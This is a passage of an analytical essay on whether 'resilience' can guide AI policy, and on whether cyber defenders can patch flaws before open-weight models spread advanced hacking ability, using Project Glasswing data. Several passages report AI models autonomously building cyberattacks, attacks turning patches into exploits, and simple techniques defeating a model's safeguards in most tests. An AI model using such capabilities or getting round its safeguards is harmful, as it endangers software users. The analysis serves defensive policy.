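Researchers on resilience can answer that resilience never required keeping things as they are. Walker, Holling and colleagues treat the ability to create a new system as a related but separate property, while the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* counts it as part of resilience. Holling later wrote of "rigidity traps", in which a society is so tightly integrated that it can't change. SI Canada, which promotes social innovation, warns that a system's resilience can hinder large-scale change. Not everyone in the field, then, assumes that whatever lasts is good.

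Walker and Cooper reply that a theory that treats every disruption as a chance to learn can absorb any criticism, so critics must oppose it on completely different terms. *Resilience as the policing of critique* also describes how governing bodies absorb criticism and use it. But this argument would fault officials for ignoring protests and also for acting on them, since acting on them counts as absorbing criticism. If claimants protest and the welfare office withdraws its faulty tool, the claimants are better off, whatever the office calls its decision.

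A more serious problem is that a concept covering both restoration and transformation gives no basis for choosing between them. An article in Common Dreams (2013) maintains that transformability and resilience "are not opposites" and gives the example of Australia's Murray-Darling basin. The basin doesn't have enough water for everyone to keep farming as they do now, so parts of it must change if the region is to survive as farmland. Any choice of which parts to change could make the region resilient, but some farmers would lose their livelihoods and others wouldn't.

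The welfare office would face a similar choice if its AI tool broke down. It could reinstall the tool, return the decisions to human staff, or persuade the legislature to pay everyone a basic income and stop assessing claims. All three would keep money going to people who need it. Choosing among them requires a view about fairness and a legitimate way of deciding, and the idea of resilience provides neither. Adding transformation to the definition makes the term easier to defend, but the critics' question still has to be settled politically.

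Another reply does more. A society that can correct itself differs from one that merely persists, and the distinction changes which measures look worthwhile:

| Measure at the welfare office | Helps payments continue | Helps people change the system |
|---|---|---|
| A backup copy of the AI tool | Yes | No |
| Courses on wording a claim so that the tool accepts it | Yes | No |
| Staff who can decide claims without the tool | Yes | Yes |
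| A court that can order the office to stop using the tool | Not always | Yes |

By this standard, an institution that nobody can alter isn't resilient, however long it lasts. A society whose hospitals work perfectly but whose members cannot influence them isn't resilient either. The standard also explains what is wrong with only teaching claimants to cope.

Preserving the power to correct mistakes has drawbacks. A court order might delay payments for weeks. A country also has to make some things hard to change, such as elections and an independent press, because a majority could otherwise vote away everyone's chance to correct the next mistake. People will disagree about what belongs in this deliberate, limited lock-in. The power to correct mistakes also doesn't guarantee justice, since a majority can use it against a minority.

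The reply keeps resilience as an aim but adds a condition that the usual definitions lack. A government that accepted the critics' point would have to ask not only whether essential services can survive a shock, but also whether the people harmed by the existing order can force a change.

### Gaining from shocks

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, proposed antifragility as an alternative to resilience in *Antifragile* (2012). He wrote, "The resilient resists shocks and stays the same; the antifragile gets better." Muscles grow stronger with exercise, and an industry can improve when its worst firms go bankrupt. If the problem with resilience is that it restores the old order, a society that improves with every shock seems like the solution.

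Ming Jin and Hyunin Lee apply the idea to AI models in *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* (2025). They object to testing a model only once, before release, because attackers keep inventing new methods and often get around a safeguard within days of an update. They argue that developers should keep exposing systems to rare and unfamiliar situations after release and use what they learn to widen the range a system can handle.

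Jin and Lee's formal argument concerns the gap between the best available plan and the plan that looks best to someone with mistaken beliefs. For example, a developer might choose a plan that seems to be worth 100 but is really worth 50 over a safer plan that seems to be worth 90. If the developer has misjudged the safer plan by at most 5, it is really worth at least 85, so the developer loses at least 35 by not choosing it. More tests of the familiar kind won't help if the mistake concerns a disaster that the developer considers impossible. The theorem supports the claim that in any sufficiently complex setting some mistaken beliefs would lead to catastrophe. This is weaker than Jin and Lee's conclusion that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex systems, because the theorem doesn't establish that developers hold those beliefs.

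Antifragility also differs less from resilience than it appears to. Jin and Lee compare resilience to a rubber band that returns to its original shape, which resembles Holling's engineering resilience. Bernardi and colleagues already use "resilience" to mean learning from each attack. Antifragility adds the advice to seek out shocks.

The advice to learn from shocks works only for small shocks. Suppose a shock of size s yields lessons worth 4s and does damage worth s², so that damage grows faster than learning. Ten shocks of size 1 leave a net gain of 30, while one shock of size 10 leaves a net loss of 60, though the total shock is the same. Jin and Lee accept this limit, since they recommend simulations and small-scale trials in which any failure is recoverable. But lessons from small failures may be of little use for understanding large ones, which is Yudkowsky's objection to learning from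 weak AI systems.

The shocks must also be survivable, and averages can hide whether they are. Suppose each shock has a 99% chance of making a company 5% stronger and a 1% chance of destroying it. After 100 shocks, only about 37% of the companies are left, though each is about 131 times as strong as it was. An industry can recover from these losses because new companies replace the ones that were destroyed, but nothing would replace humanity.

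Antifragility does not favour good institutions over bad ones either. A secret police force that studies every failed uprising and gets better at preventing the next one gains from shocks in the way Taleb describes.

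## Whether resilience can be a goal or only a description

A police state that restores order within days of any unrest does well on every formal measure of resilience. Suppose a protest cuts business to 40% of normal, the police arrest the organisers, and business recovers in a straight line over three days. By the engineers' measure, the loss is 60 × 3 ÷ 2 = 90 percent-days. In a democracy, strikes might reduce business only to 80%, but the same steady recovery might take 60 days, a loss of 600 percent-days. The police state also absorbs large shocks without changing regime, which is Holling's ecological resilience, and it adapts because its police learn from each protest.

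If resilience were good in itself, a cruel regime's ability to survive protest would count in its favour, even if its cruelty counted for more. But if one of two equally cruel regimes would fall after a month of protest and the other would survive, few people would call the survivor better in any respect. Hospitals may need calm streets, but that is a reason to value working hospitals, and it applies equally to a peaceful change of government that keeps them open.

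The test requires only one possible regime that is both cruel and resilient, so it is unaffected even if real police states may be weaker than they look, as the trout of Lake Michigan were before their population collapsed. *The relationship between resilience and sustainable development of ecological-economic systems* (Derissen, Quaas and Baumgärtner, 2009) quotes Holling and Brian Walker, who wrote that resilience is "not necessarily a good thing" and gave Stalin's regime as an example. Many resilience researchers accept this but disagree about whether the word can do more than describe, and whether a government can sensibly aim at what it describes.

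### Resilience of what, to what

The ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues asked "Resilience of What to What?" in the title of a 2001 paper. Thorén and Olsson (2017), in *Is resilience a normative concept?*, answer with a schema in which a system S is resilient if it can absorb a disturbance D while keeping some property I. The letter I stands for identity, because a system that loses this property has become something else.

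They compare an egg with a tennis ball, each squeezed between two fingers. If I, the property the observer cares about, is an unbroken shell, the ball is more resilient, because it gives way under pressure that would crack the egg. If I is keeping the same shape throughout, the egg does better, at least until it cracks, because the ball gives way by losing its shape. The objects are the same in both cases, so which one is more resilient depends on the observer's choice of I.

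A normative concept tells people what is good or what they should do. Thorén and Olsson follow the philosopher Bernard Williams, who distinguished three kinds of concept. Descriptive concepts, such as "small" or "electron", apply because of how the world is and don't give anyone a reason to act. Evaluative concepts, such as "good", do give a reason to act. Thick concepts, such as "courage" and "cruelty", do both. Thorén and Olsson argue that resilience is not thick, because it is good in a democracy and bad in a system of oppression, whereas courage is never bad in itself, even when it gets someone killed. They conclude that resilience is descriptive once somebody has fixed S, D and I.

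Whether a community is resilient can depend on how the community is defined. Suppose a flood drives everyone out of a coastal village, and the villagers settle together in a town inland. The community has collapsed if it is defined as the people living in that place, but it has adapted if it is defined by their relationships with one another. One geographer treated seasonal migration as a sign of resilience, and the displacement of a population as often a sign that resilience had broken down. Others argued that even the mass exodus from the American Dust Bowl was an adaptation to a changing climate. They could all agree on how many people left and where they went, and still disagree on whether the communities were resilient.

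The choice can have political consequences. Mining and other industries have reduced the land on which the Sámi, an indigenous people of northern Europe, can herd reindeer. Their resilience is low if being Sámi is mainly about herding, but high if it is mainly about language, because governments have recognised the Sámi languages and more people now speak them. A government that prefers the linguistic definition can report success while the herders lose their land. Similarly, the Arctic Council's 2016 resilience report praised the people of Kiruna, a Swedish mining town, for their willingness to move so that the ground under their homes could be mined. Critics replied that some of the responses the report described could equally be signs of collapse and subordination.

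Thorén and Olsson think this leaves researchers with a dilemma. Researchers can say that each society has only one correct description, which is a bold claim about what societies are. Or they can accept several descriptions, in which case their values help determine which one they use. Thorén and Olsson lean towards accepting several, though they don't think all descriptions are equally good. The dilemma is less serious where people agree on what a system is for. Banks, shops and customers all want payments to go through, so few would object to that choice of I. People are unlikely to agree as widely on what makes a nation the same nation.

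A vague word can conceal these disagreements, so an interior minister and a protest leader might both vote for a national resilience fund. Brand and Jax (2007, reprinted in the anthology *Community Resilience to Climate Change*) sorted ten definitions of resilience into descriptive, normative and hybrid ones. They call resilience a "boundary object", a term that different groups can share without meaning the same thing by it. This helps ecologists, economists and officials work together. But they warn that such terms can hide conflicts and power relations, as they think "sustainability" has done.

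Policymakers already use resilience as a goal, though philosophers still disagree about whether it can be one. *Geographies of resilience* describes how resilience turned from a descriptive concept into a normative agenda in disaster policy, and argues that both the concept and the agenda are needed. Keessen, Hamer and colleagues (2013), in *The Concept of Resilience from a Normative Perspective*, observe that resilience is becoming a central standard for judging climate adaptation policies. It therefore matters whether governments can pursue resilience without hiding what they value.

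### Where values enter the mathematics

Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in 1991, makes the choice explicit. It studies how a system can stay within limits that somebody has set. Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, used it to calculate resilience in five steps:

1. Describe the system's state x and how it changes: dx/dt = f(x, u), where u is a control, something that a manager can do.
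2. Choose a set K of acceptable states.
3. Find the viability kernel, the states from which some sequence of controls can keep the system inside K for the whole period of interest, T.
4. For every other state, find the lowest cost of getting back. The cost is zero inside the kernel and infinite if the system is outside K when the period ends.
5. Take the worst state that the disturbance might cause. Resilience is 1 divided by the cost of recovering from it.

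The kernel is often smaller than K. A car heading for a cliff is in an acceptable place until it goes over, but past a certain point braking can't save it. Similarly, a country's payment system might work well today even though fraud is growing too fast for any available measure to stop.

Martin's example is a lake that turns murky when it receives too much phosphorus from farm fertiliser. In the model's units, the water counts as clear if its phosphorus is at most 0.5, and farming is profitable if the yearly input is at least 0.1. A lake manager could choose K to be the states with clear water, farmers could choose the states with profitable farms, and a regional government could choose the states with both.

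These choices can lead to opposite results. Suppose a storm washes extra phosphorus into the lake. In this model, the farmers' profits depend only on how much fertiliser they use, so the storm doesn't affect them. Under the farmers' K, the cost of recovery is zero and resilience is infinite. But in one version of the model, the change to murky water is irreversible. If the storm adds enough phosphorus to cause that change, the lake's resilience under the manager's K is zero.

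The cost function also involves a choice. Martin first assumed that the farmers refuse to lose any money and measured cost as the time the lake stays murky. The best policy is then to cut fertiliser as fast as possible to the lowest profitable level and keep it there, although this fails to clear some lakes. She then allowed temporary losses and weighted the farmers' losses and the murky water separately. Under this cost function, the best policy is to cut fertiliser below the profitable level, which clears the lake sooner, and then raise it again, with the depth of the cut depending on the weights. Two situations that are equally resilient under one cost function may differ in resilience under the other.

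Later work made the model more realistic. *Lake eutrophication* added the phosphorus stored in sediment, which Martin had left out for simplicity. *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* replaced her yes-or-no kernel with the set of states from which the system has a high probability of staying acceptable for a long time. Guillaume Deffuant and Nigel Gilbert edited a book on such methods in 2011. Field measurements can show whether the sediment matters, but not whether swimmers should count for more than farmers or how high a probability is enough.

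Martin leaves out what the managing institution spends on its controls, because she is measuring how far the system departs from the goal. This makes sense for a ministry that pays for inspectors. Applying the rule to a police state would require care, because mass arrests are a control that mainly harms the people imprisoned. If neither K nor the cost function includes them, their suffering won't affect the result.

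### One society, two verdicts

The police-state test becomes a calculation if we imagine a society with only two possible states, quiet and open. In the quiet state, the streets are calm because the government's opponents are silent or in prison. In the open state, people criticise the government and demonstrate. Hospitals and power stations work equally well in both. The recovery time after a disturbance is the number of days until the society is back in K and can stay there, and it counts as infinite if it is more than a year.

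The interior minister chooses K = {quiet}. The disturbance is a mass protest, which moves the society into the open state, and the control is mass arrests. The streets are quiet again after three days and stay quiet, so resilience is 1/3.

A citizens' group chooses K = {open}. Its members treat the mass arrests as the disturbance, and their controls are strikes, petitions and lawsuits. None of these reopens politics within a year, so the cost is infinite and resilience is zero. The group and the minister agree on every fact but want to preserve different things, so the group counts as a disturbance the same arrests that the minister counts as a remedy.

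Now suppose a reform makes the courts independent. Judges free the protesters within ten days of any mass arrest and forbid the police to repeat it.

| | Minister's K: quiet streets | Citizens' K: open opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Mass protest | Mass arrests |
| Available controls | Arrests | Strikes, petitions, lawsuits |
| Resilience before the reform | 1/3 | 0 |
| Resilience after the reform | 0 | 1/10 |

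An adviser told only to maximise the country's resilience would have to oppose the reform under the minister's K and support it under the citizens' K. More data wouldn't resolve the conflict, because both calculations are already correct.

A government takes a position even if it chooses a K that both sides accept, such as all states in which hospitals and power stations work, because it leaves political freedom off the list of things to protect. Both the quiet state and the open state meet that standard, so neither protests nor arrests ever take the society out of K, and its resilience to them is infinite before and after the reform. This K is close to the "essential functions" in most definitions of societal resilience.

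Resilience also depends on the length of the period. If the minister allowed only two days for recovery, the police state would score zero even by the minister's own K. If the regime falls after 20 years, and the citizens look 30 years ahead instead of one, the resilience of open politics rises from zero to 1/7,300.

### A description, a means or a moral idea

People who treat resilience as purely descriptive can argue that this lets opponents agree on the facts. The minister and the citizens can both accept that the regime recovers from protests in three days. Reformers need to know this, and they couldn't call the regime resilient if the word applied only to things they approved of. Cañizares Gaztelu, in *The Normativity of Resilience*, a 2020 conference paper, attributes this view to the Resilience Alliance, a research network that developed many of Holling's ideas. Its members conclude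 that officials should manage resilience rather than simply increase it, because a society stuck in poverty may need less of it.

Cañizares Gaztelu rejects two arguments that resilience is only a description. The first is that resilience is too imprecise to guide action. He answers that "justice" is imprecise too, and nobody concludes that it is merely a description. The second is that resilience is sometimes bad. He replies that efficiency is sometimes bad too, because an efficient killing machine is worse than an inefficient one, yet people still treat efficiency as a value.

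The comparison with efficiency shows that something can be a value without always being good. But efficiency is valuable only as a means to something else, so the comparison doesn't show that resilience is valuable in itself. Cañizares Gaztelu goes further and suggests that some forms of resilience are virtues. That may be true of a person who recovers from a loss, but in the account he uses, a virtue involves good motives, which a power grid doesn't have.

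He is more convincing about normality. To recover is to return to normal, and people who call a state normal are usually treating it as a standard. This is also the main difficulty for the descriptive view, because a researcher can measure resilience impartially only after somebody has chosen what to preserve. Thorén and Olsson warn that if the researcher then publishes a single score, readers may mistake that choice for a scientific finding.

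On the instrumental view, resilience becomes a legitimate goal once someone specifies what it should protect. A health ministry can decide to keep emergency departments open through a cyberattack, spend money on it, and succeed or fail, whereas the instruction "be resilient" is too vague to use. The ministry's goal is worthwhile because emergency care is worthwhile. This view also explains the case of the police state, whose resilience is valuable to the minister as a means of staying in power, an end other people have no reason to share.

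An obstacle to this view is that resilience may be the wrong means even to a good end. Derissen and her co-authors modelled a society that needs both fish and timber. It can settle into a state with both, with fish only or with timber only. They call its development sustainable if the well-being that people get from the two resources stays above a minimum, and resilience means that a shock doesn't tip the society from one basin of attraction into another. Whether sustainability requires resilience depends on where the acceptable states lie. The same four cases can occur in a payment system:

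| Where the acceptable states lie | Is the resilience of the current system necessary or sufficient? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the current basin only, including its resting state | Both | Cards work well, and nothing else would |
| In several basins, including their resting states | Sufficient, not necessary | If cards failed, people would settle on bank transfers that work just as well |
| In the current basin, but not at its resting state | Necessary, not sufficient | Cards work today, but rising fees will eventually exclude the poor |
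| Outside the current basin | Neither, and it prevents improvement | Cards already exclude the poor, and every attempt at reform fails |

*The relationship between resilience and sustainability of ecological-economic systems*, published in 2011, concludes that policymakers need criteria besides resilience. Its model is simple and was not fitted to a real fishery, but the result depends only on whether the acceptable states coincide with the states the system tends to return to.

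This is a serious objection to protecting an existing arrangement for its own sake. It is much weaker if the government's goal is to protect the service people need instead of the system that currently provides it. A ministry whose goal is that everyone can pay for food has no reason to rescue the card network if bank transfers would do. A card network that excludes the poor would also fail that goal, however quickly it recovers from attacks.

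Doorn, Gardoni and Murphy (2019), in *A Multidisciplinary Definition and Evaluation of Resilience*, think that the definition of resilience should include social justice. They start from the view that engineering exists to promote people's well-being. After a disaster, well-being depends both on how fast engineers repair the infrastructure and on social and economic conditions, which determine what the damage and repairs mean for each person. They propose to specify the formal concept of resilience using the capability approach, which judges people's well-being by what they are actually able to do and be.

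Suppose an attack leaves a rich district and a poor one without electricity for four days, and power then returns everywhere at once. Each has lost 400 percent-days of supply (100% for four days), so an engineer would call them equally resilient. But suppose generators and savings let 95% of people in the rich district still eat properly, keep their medicines cold and earn a living. The other 5% lose these abilities for four days, a loss of 20 percent-days. In the poor district, half the residents lose them, and recovery takes 30 days, at a steady rate, because people have to make up for lost wages. Their loss is 50 × 30 ÷ 2 = 750 percent-days, far more than in the rich district, even though both districts lost the same amount of supply.

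Critics can reply that a definition of resilience that includes justice mixes disagreements about facts with disagreements about justice. Two researchers who agree on all the facts about the power cut might still disagree about which district is resilient because they hold different theories of justice. If a city's resilience score rises, readers can't tell whether repairs got faster or their benefits became fairer. And if the definition rules out calling an unjust regime resilient, people still need another word for its ability to survive. The definition would also leave out some things that matter, since a government could restore everyone's food and medicine fairly and still imprison its critics.

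Putting justice into K keeps most of what Doorn and colleagues want without changing the meaning of resilience. Suppose a regional standard requires that 70% of residents keep the basic abilities at the worst moment of a power cut. If the two districts have equal populations, the average is 72.5% and the region passes. If the standard applies to each district separately, the poor district fails. Resilience means the same thing in both calculations, and the moral choice behind the different results is explicit.

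Doorn and colleagues could answer that planners will often leave justice out if they are free to. This is a good reason to require a statement of who benefits in any resilience policy, but a weaker reason to build one theory of justice into the definition of resilience. On balance, the instrumental answer is the most useful of the three, provided that governments have to state the end they are pursuing and whom it serves.

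### What an AI policy has to specify

Martin lists six things on which resilience depends: the state of the system, the property to maintain, the expected disturbances, the cost of restoring the property, the available controls and the period of interest. A policy on AI can cover most of this by answering five questions:

- **Of what?** Which function does the policy protect, and what is the lowest acceptable level of service?
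- **To what?** Which shock should the function survive, and how large a one?
- **For whom?** Who has to stay above the minimum, and who bears the costs?
- **Over what time?** How soon must service return, and how long must it last?
- **By what means?** Which responses are not allowed, even if they work?

The question about means is meant to rule out a police state. A government could specify a decent function, a realistic shock, the whole population and a short deadline, and then meet the target with mass surveillance.

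The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* answers only some of these questions. Bengio and colleagues apply their four functions (resisting, absorbing, recovering and adapting) to societal systems in general and to any shock or harm that general-purpose AI might cause.

| Question | What the definition and its four functions specify | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Of what? | "Societal systems", which should maintain "critical functions" | Which functions, and at what level |
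| To what? | Shocks and harms associated with general-purpose AI | The size of the shock |
| For whom? | Nothing | Who is protected, and who pays |
| Over what time? | What happens before, during and after a shock | Any deadline |
| By what means? | Nothing | Limits on the response |

A police state could meet this definition. Suppose a video forged with AI brings crowds into the streets. The government had already tried to keep such videos offline (resistance). It keeps the ministries running during the protest (absorption), clears the squares within three days (recovery), and then installs more cameras to identify people sooner next time (adaptation). Bengio and colleagues describe recovery as helping to "restore normal function", and in this country normal function includes imprisoning critics.

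They warn that AI systems that help a government analyse large amounts of data could also enable surveillance and social control. But this warning is about a tool, and the definition does not exclude a society that uses the tool this way.

Bengio and colleagues state that their report is not prescriptive and that governments should be able to act on their own communities' values, so it would be unfair to blame this scientific survey for not setting policy. The panel that advised them included experts nominated by China, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland, and a thin definition of resilience is useful to readers with such different political systems. It would be a mistake for a ministry to copy that definition into a law or a budget as if it were a target.

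AI's effect on jobs shows what a ministry would miss. Suppose half of a country's translators lose their work to AI while the economy keeps growing. The country has fully absorbed the shock if K requires only that national output stay at last year's level, but it may fail if K requires that every displaced worker earn at least 80% of their old income within a year. Bengio and colleagues mention unemployment insurance and retraining as possible resilience measures, but neither would be needed to meet the output standard.

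Assessments of whole countries have the same gap. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* includes a trial assessment of Australia. It had no defined ideal state of resilience and no comparable scores for other countries, so it was hard to judge whether Australia's performance was adequate. K would supply an ideal state, or at least a minimum one. The paper also acknowledges that its framework is "not fully neutral". The framework includes democracy among the conditions that affect a society's vulnerability, alongside the government's control of its territory. A police state would probably do badly on democracy and well on territorial control, so its overall result would depend on how an analyst weighted the two.

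A usable specification for the five hospitals that share an AI admissions tool might read as follows. If the tool fails for up to a week, every emergency department must assess urgent patients within an hour of arrival. They have six hours after the failure to reach this standard and must keep to it until the tool works again. The standard applies to each hospital separately, and to patients who have no phone or don't speak the national language. Staff may postpone routine operations, but they may not turn away people without insurance. The health ministry pays for the extra staff. Inspectors could test all of this in a drill, and anyone who disagreed could point to the clause they wanted to change.

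If the list describes the shock by its effect, the hospitals can avoid the error of preparing only for expected threats, which Linkov and colleagues' "threat agnostic" approach is also meant to avoid. "The tool fails for up to a week" covers a cyberattack, a faulty update, a bankrupt supplier and causes that nobody has thought of. Readers of the specification can also see that it doesn't cover a failure that lasts a month.

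Kapoor and Narayanan propose making resilience central to AI policy, but their definition of resilience doesn't settle whose harm counts. Their wider programme does name things to protect, such as the foundations of democracy. Someone who rejected those aims could accept the definition and still reject most of their policies.

Researchers can calculate what each choice of K would cost, but they have no special authority to choose it. That decision belongs to legislatures, courts and the people who would have to live with the minimum if it were set too low. They may also change their minds. Martin points out that people who want a clear lake today might prefer, a few years later, to use it to absorb farm waste. A resilience law therefore needs both a deadline for restoring what it protects and a date on which legislators must review what it should protect.

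## Whether defences can be ready before capabilities spread

A legal deadline for restoring a service is little help if attackers can strike before anyone has had time to prepare. Two lengths of time determine whether that happens. Let L be the length in months of Toner's adaptation buffer, which runs from a capability's first appearance to its wide availability. Let A be the number of months defenders need, counted from the same first appearance. Society is then exposed for

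A − L

months, or not at all if A is smaller than L.

If access takes six months to spread (L) and defenders need nine months to prepare (A), the exposure lasts three months. A government could remove it by restricting access for three more months, or defenders could finish three months sooner. Both have the same effect in the formula, but a delay holds back everyone who would have put the model to good use, while faster defence costs whoever employs the engineers more money.

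### What the formula leaves out

The formula's main fault is that it treats defence as finished on a particular day. In practice, some organisations repair their software within hours and others never do. A more realistic assumption is that defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every three months, which leaves a quarter after six months and an eighth after nine. The number never reaches zero, so no value of A is long enough for defenders to repair every flaw.

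Exposure can then be added up over time, like the lost service in an outage. One unit of exposure is equivalent to all the original flaws staying open for a month. If the capability spreads after six months, the exposure from then on comes to about 1.08 units. Three more months of restricted access would halve it to 0.54. If defenders instead speed up and repair half of the remaining flaws every two months, an eighth of the flaws remain when the capability spreads, as with the delay, but they are fixed sooner, so the total is only 0.36. Faster repair reduces exposure more than the simple formula suggests because it continues to help after a restriction would have ended.

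New capabilities also keep appearing. If an important one appears every four months and each takes nine months to deal with, defenders are always working on two or three at once. A then grows, because the same engineers have to handle all of them.

### How long the head start lasts

Researchers usually treat the release of a comparable open-weight model as the end of L, because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are public. Estimates of L range from about 3 to 12 months.

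*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first public closed model to reach a given score on a general index to the day a major open model with the same score became available. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days since. The 64-day figure is the better estimate of L for that level of ability, because it is the time defenders had between the two releases.

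The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out. L depends on the fastest developer anywhere, so an American law against open releases would not have lengthened those 64 days. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An earlier private model gives defenders extra time only if the company lets them use it.

Other researchers have used different tests, and their estimates vary. The main estimates come from *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI; Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*; *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI); and *How far behind are open models?*, which combines 17 benchmarks.

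| Test | How far open models trail | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Combined index of hacking benchmarks | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
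| Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The gap between public and private benchmarks probably arises because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. If so, someone who relied on public tests would think a capability had spread when open models could only imitate it on familiar problems.

The gap between open and closed models also seems to depend on the length of the task. AISI's short tasks each test one skill, such as analysing an unfamiliar program. One of its long tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. An open model can match a closed one at most of the steps and still fail to complete them in sequence. AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't always tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking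 skill or because it planned poorly.

Developers can also copy some abilities more easily than others. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index. Yet in tests by NIST, the US standards agency, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in in 41 attempts, while the best models averaged 20 out of 41. The Decoder suggests that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one, may explain this weakness. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so anyone who collected Claude's answers would get few examples of advanced hacking to learn from.

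But hacking ability doesn't always spread more slowly. GLM-5.2 is an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI (2026), the NIST centre that tests AI models, judged it to be about six months behind overall but only four months behind at hacking. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the next version to find security flaws. L for a given capability therefore depends partly on whether any developer of open models decides to pursue it.

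It also depends on whose access is being considered. An open model may still need more computing power than most criminals own, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware caught up with the most advanced ones within a year. Open models can also be much cheaper to use. One long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open but didn't get as far.

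### Project Glasswing and its head start

Cybersecurity has provided the main real test of whether defenders can use such a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, rather than to the public, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had anything similar. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that about 150 more organisations joined later.

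Anthropic's lead over its closest rival lasted less than a month. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step simulated attack in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. No earlier model had completed it. But a rival's closed model is less of a threat than an open one, because its developer can still watch for misuse and cut off customers.

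The longer head start ended in late August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3 after holding back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they acknowledge that the model can help defenders. They put L at about five months, while Barry's index gives six to seven months for the same model.

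Later evidence points to a similar figure. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that an open model from November matched a closed one from June on three new simulated networks. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same since July, while the hacking ability available to everyone has risen.

### Many flaws found, few repaired

Defenders used the time well to find flaws. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

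Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 of these projects itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. The security company VulnCheck has followed the ledger since it appeared, most recently in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives newer figures from Anthropic.

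| Date in 2026 | Which flaws | Number | Fixed | Share fixed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14% | Anthropic |
| 22 May | All flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | Cloud Security Alliance |
| 2 November | All findings in the ledger's total | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% | VulnCheck |
| 30 November | Flaws identified in 680 projects | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | EconoTimes |

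The shares differ mostly because they cover different groups of flaws. VulnCheck's total includes thousands of findings that nobody had yet passed on to the software's maintainers, who can't repair a flaw they haven't heard about. The ledger also seems to miss some repairs. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed in September that it listed 202 fixes, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its own dashboard.

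The security writer Bruce Schneier, commenting on the May figures, found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing details (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic is withholding them because of the industry convention of keeping a flaw secret for up to 90 days, so that users can update before attackers learn of it. This protects users, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the results while they matter most.

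The late November count is probably the fairest of the four. Based on that count, maintainers appear to have repaired about one flaw in eight after nearly eight months. A comparable open model had by then been available for three months. The true share may be higher, because some repairs go unannounced and Anthropic reported many of the flaws late. Even so, A was clearly longer than L for much of this software.

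The backlog is less alarming than its size suggests, because many of the findings are minor or wrong. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed 91% as real, but only 62% as serious. Maintainers have been stricter. Of the flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude had called 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being security flaws. But somebody still has to read each report to judge whether the flaw is real and serious, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

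Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, but that average leaves out flaws still waiting for repair. If a volunteer needs two weeks for each repair and does them one at a time, twenty reports received on the same day would take 40 weeks to clear, far longer than the five-month head start. A model that is better at finding flaws lengthens this queue unless it also helps with the repairs.

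Duplicate findings on the ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, which Garrity attributes to the delay in reporting. A duplicate can be good news if another defender has already repaired the flaw, but it also shows that other people can find the same flaws, and some of them may be criminals.

Organisations that own their code, and so don't have to persuade an overworked outsider to accept a repair, did much better. Companies using a related Anthropic product repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

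### After the repair

A software patch protects users only once they install it. Publishing one can temporarily increase the danger, because the change reveals where the flaw was. Turning a patch into an attack used to require scarce experts, which gave users some time to install it. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could produce attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches.

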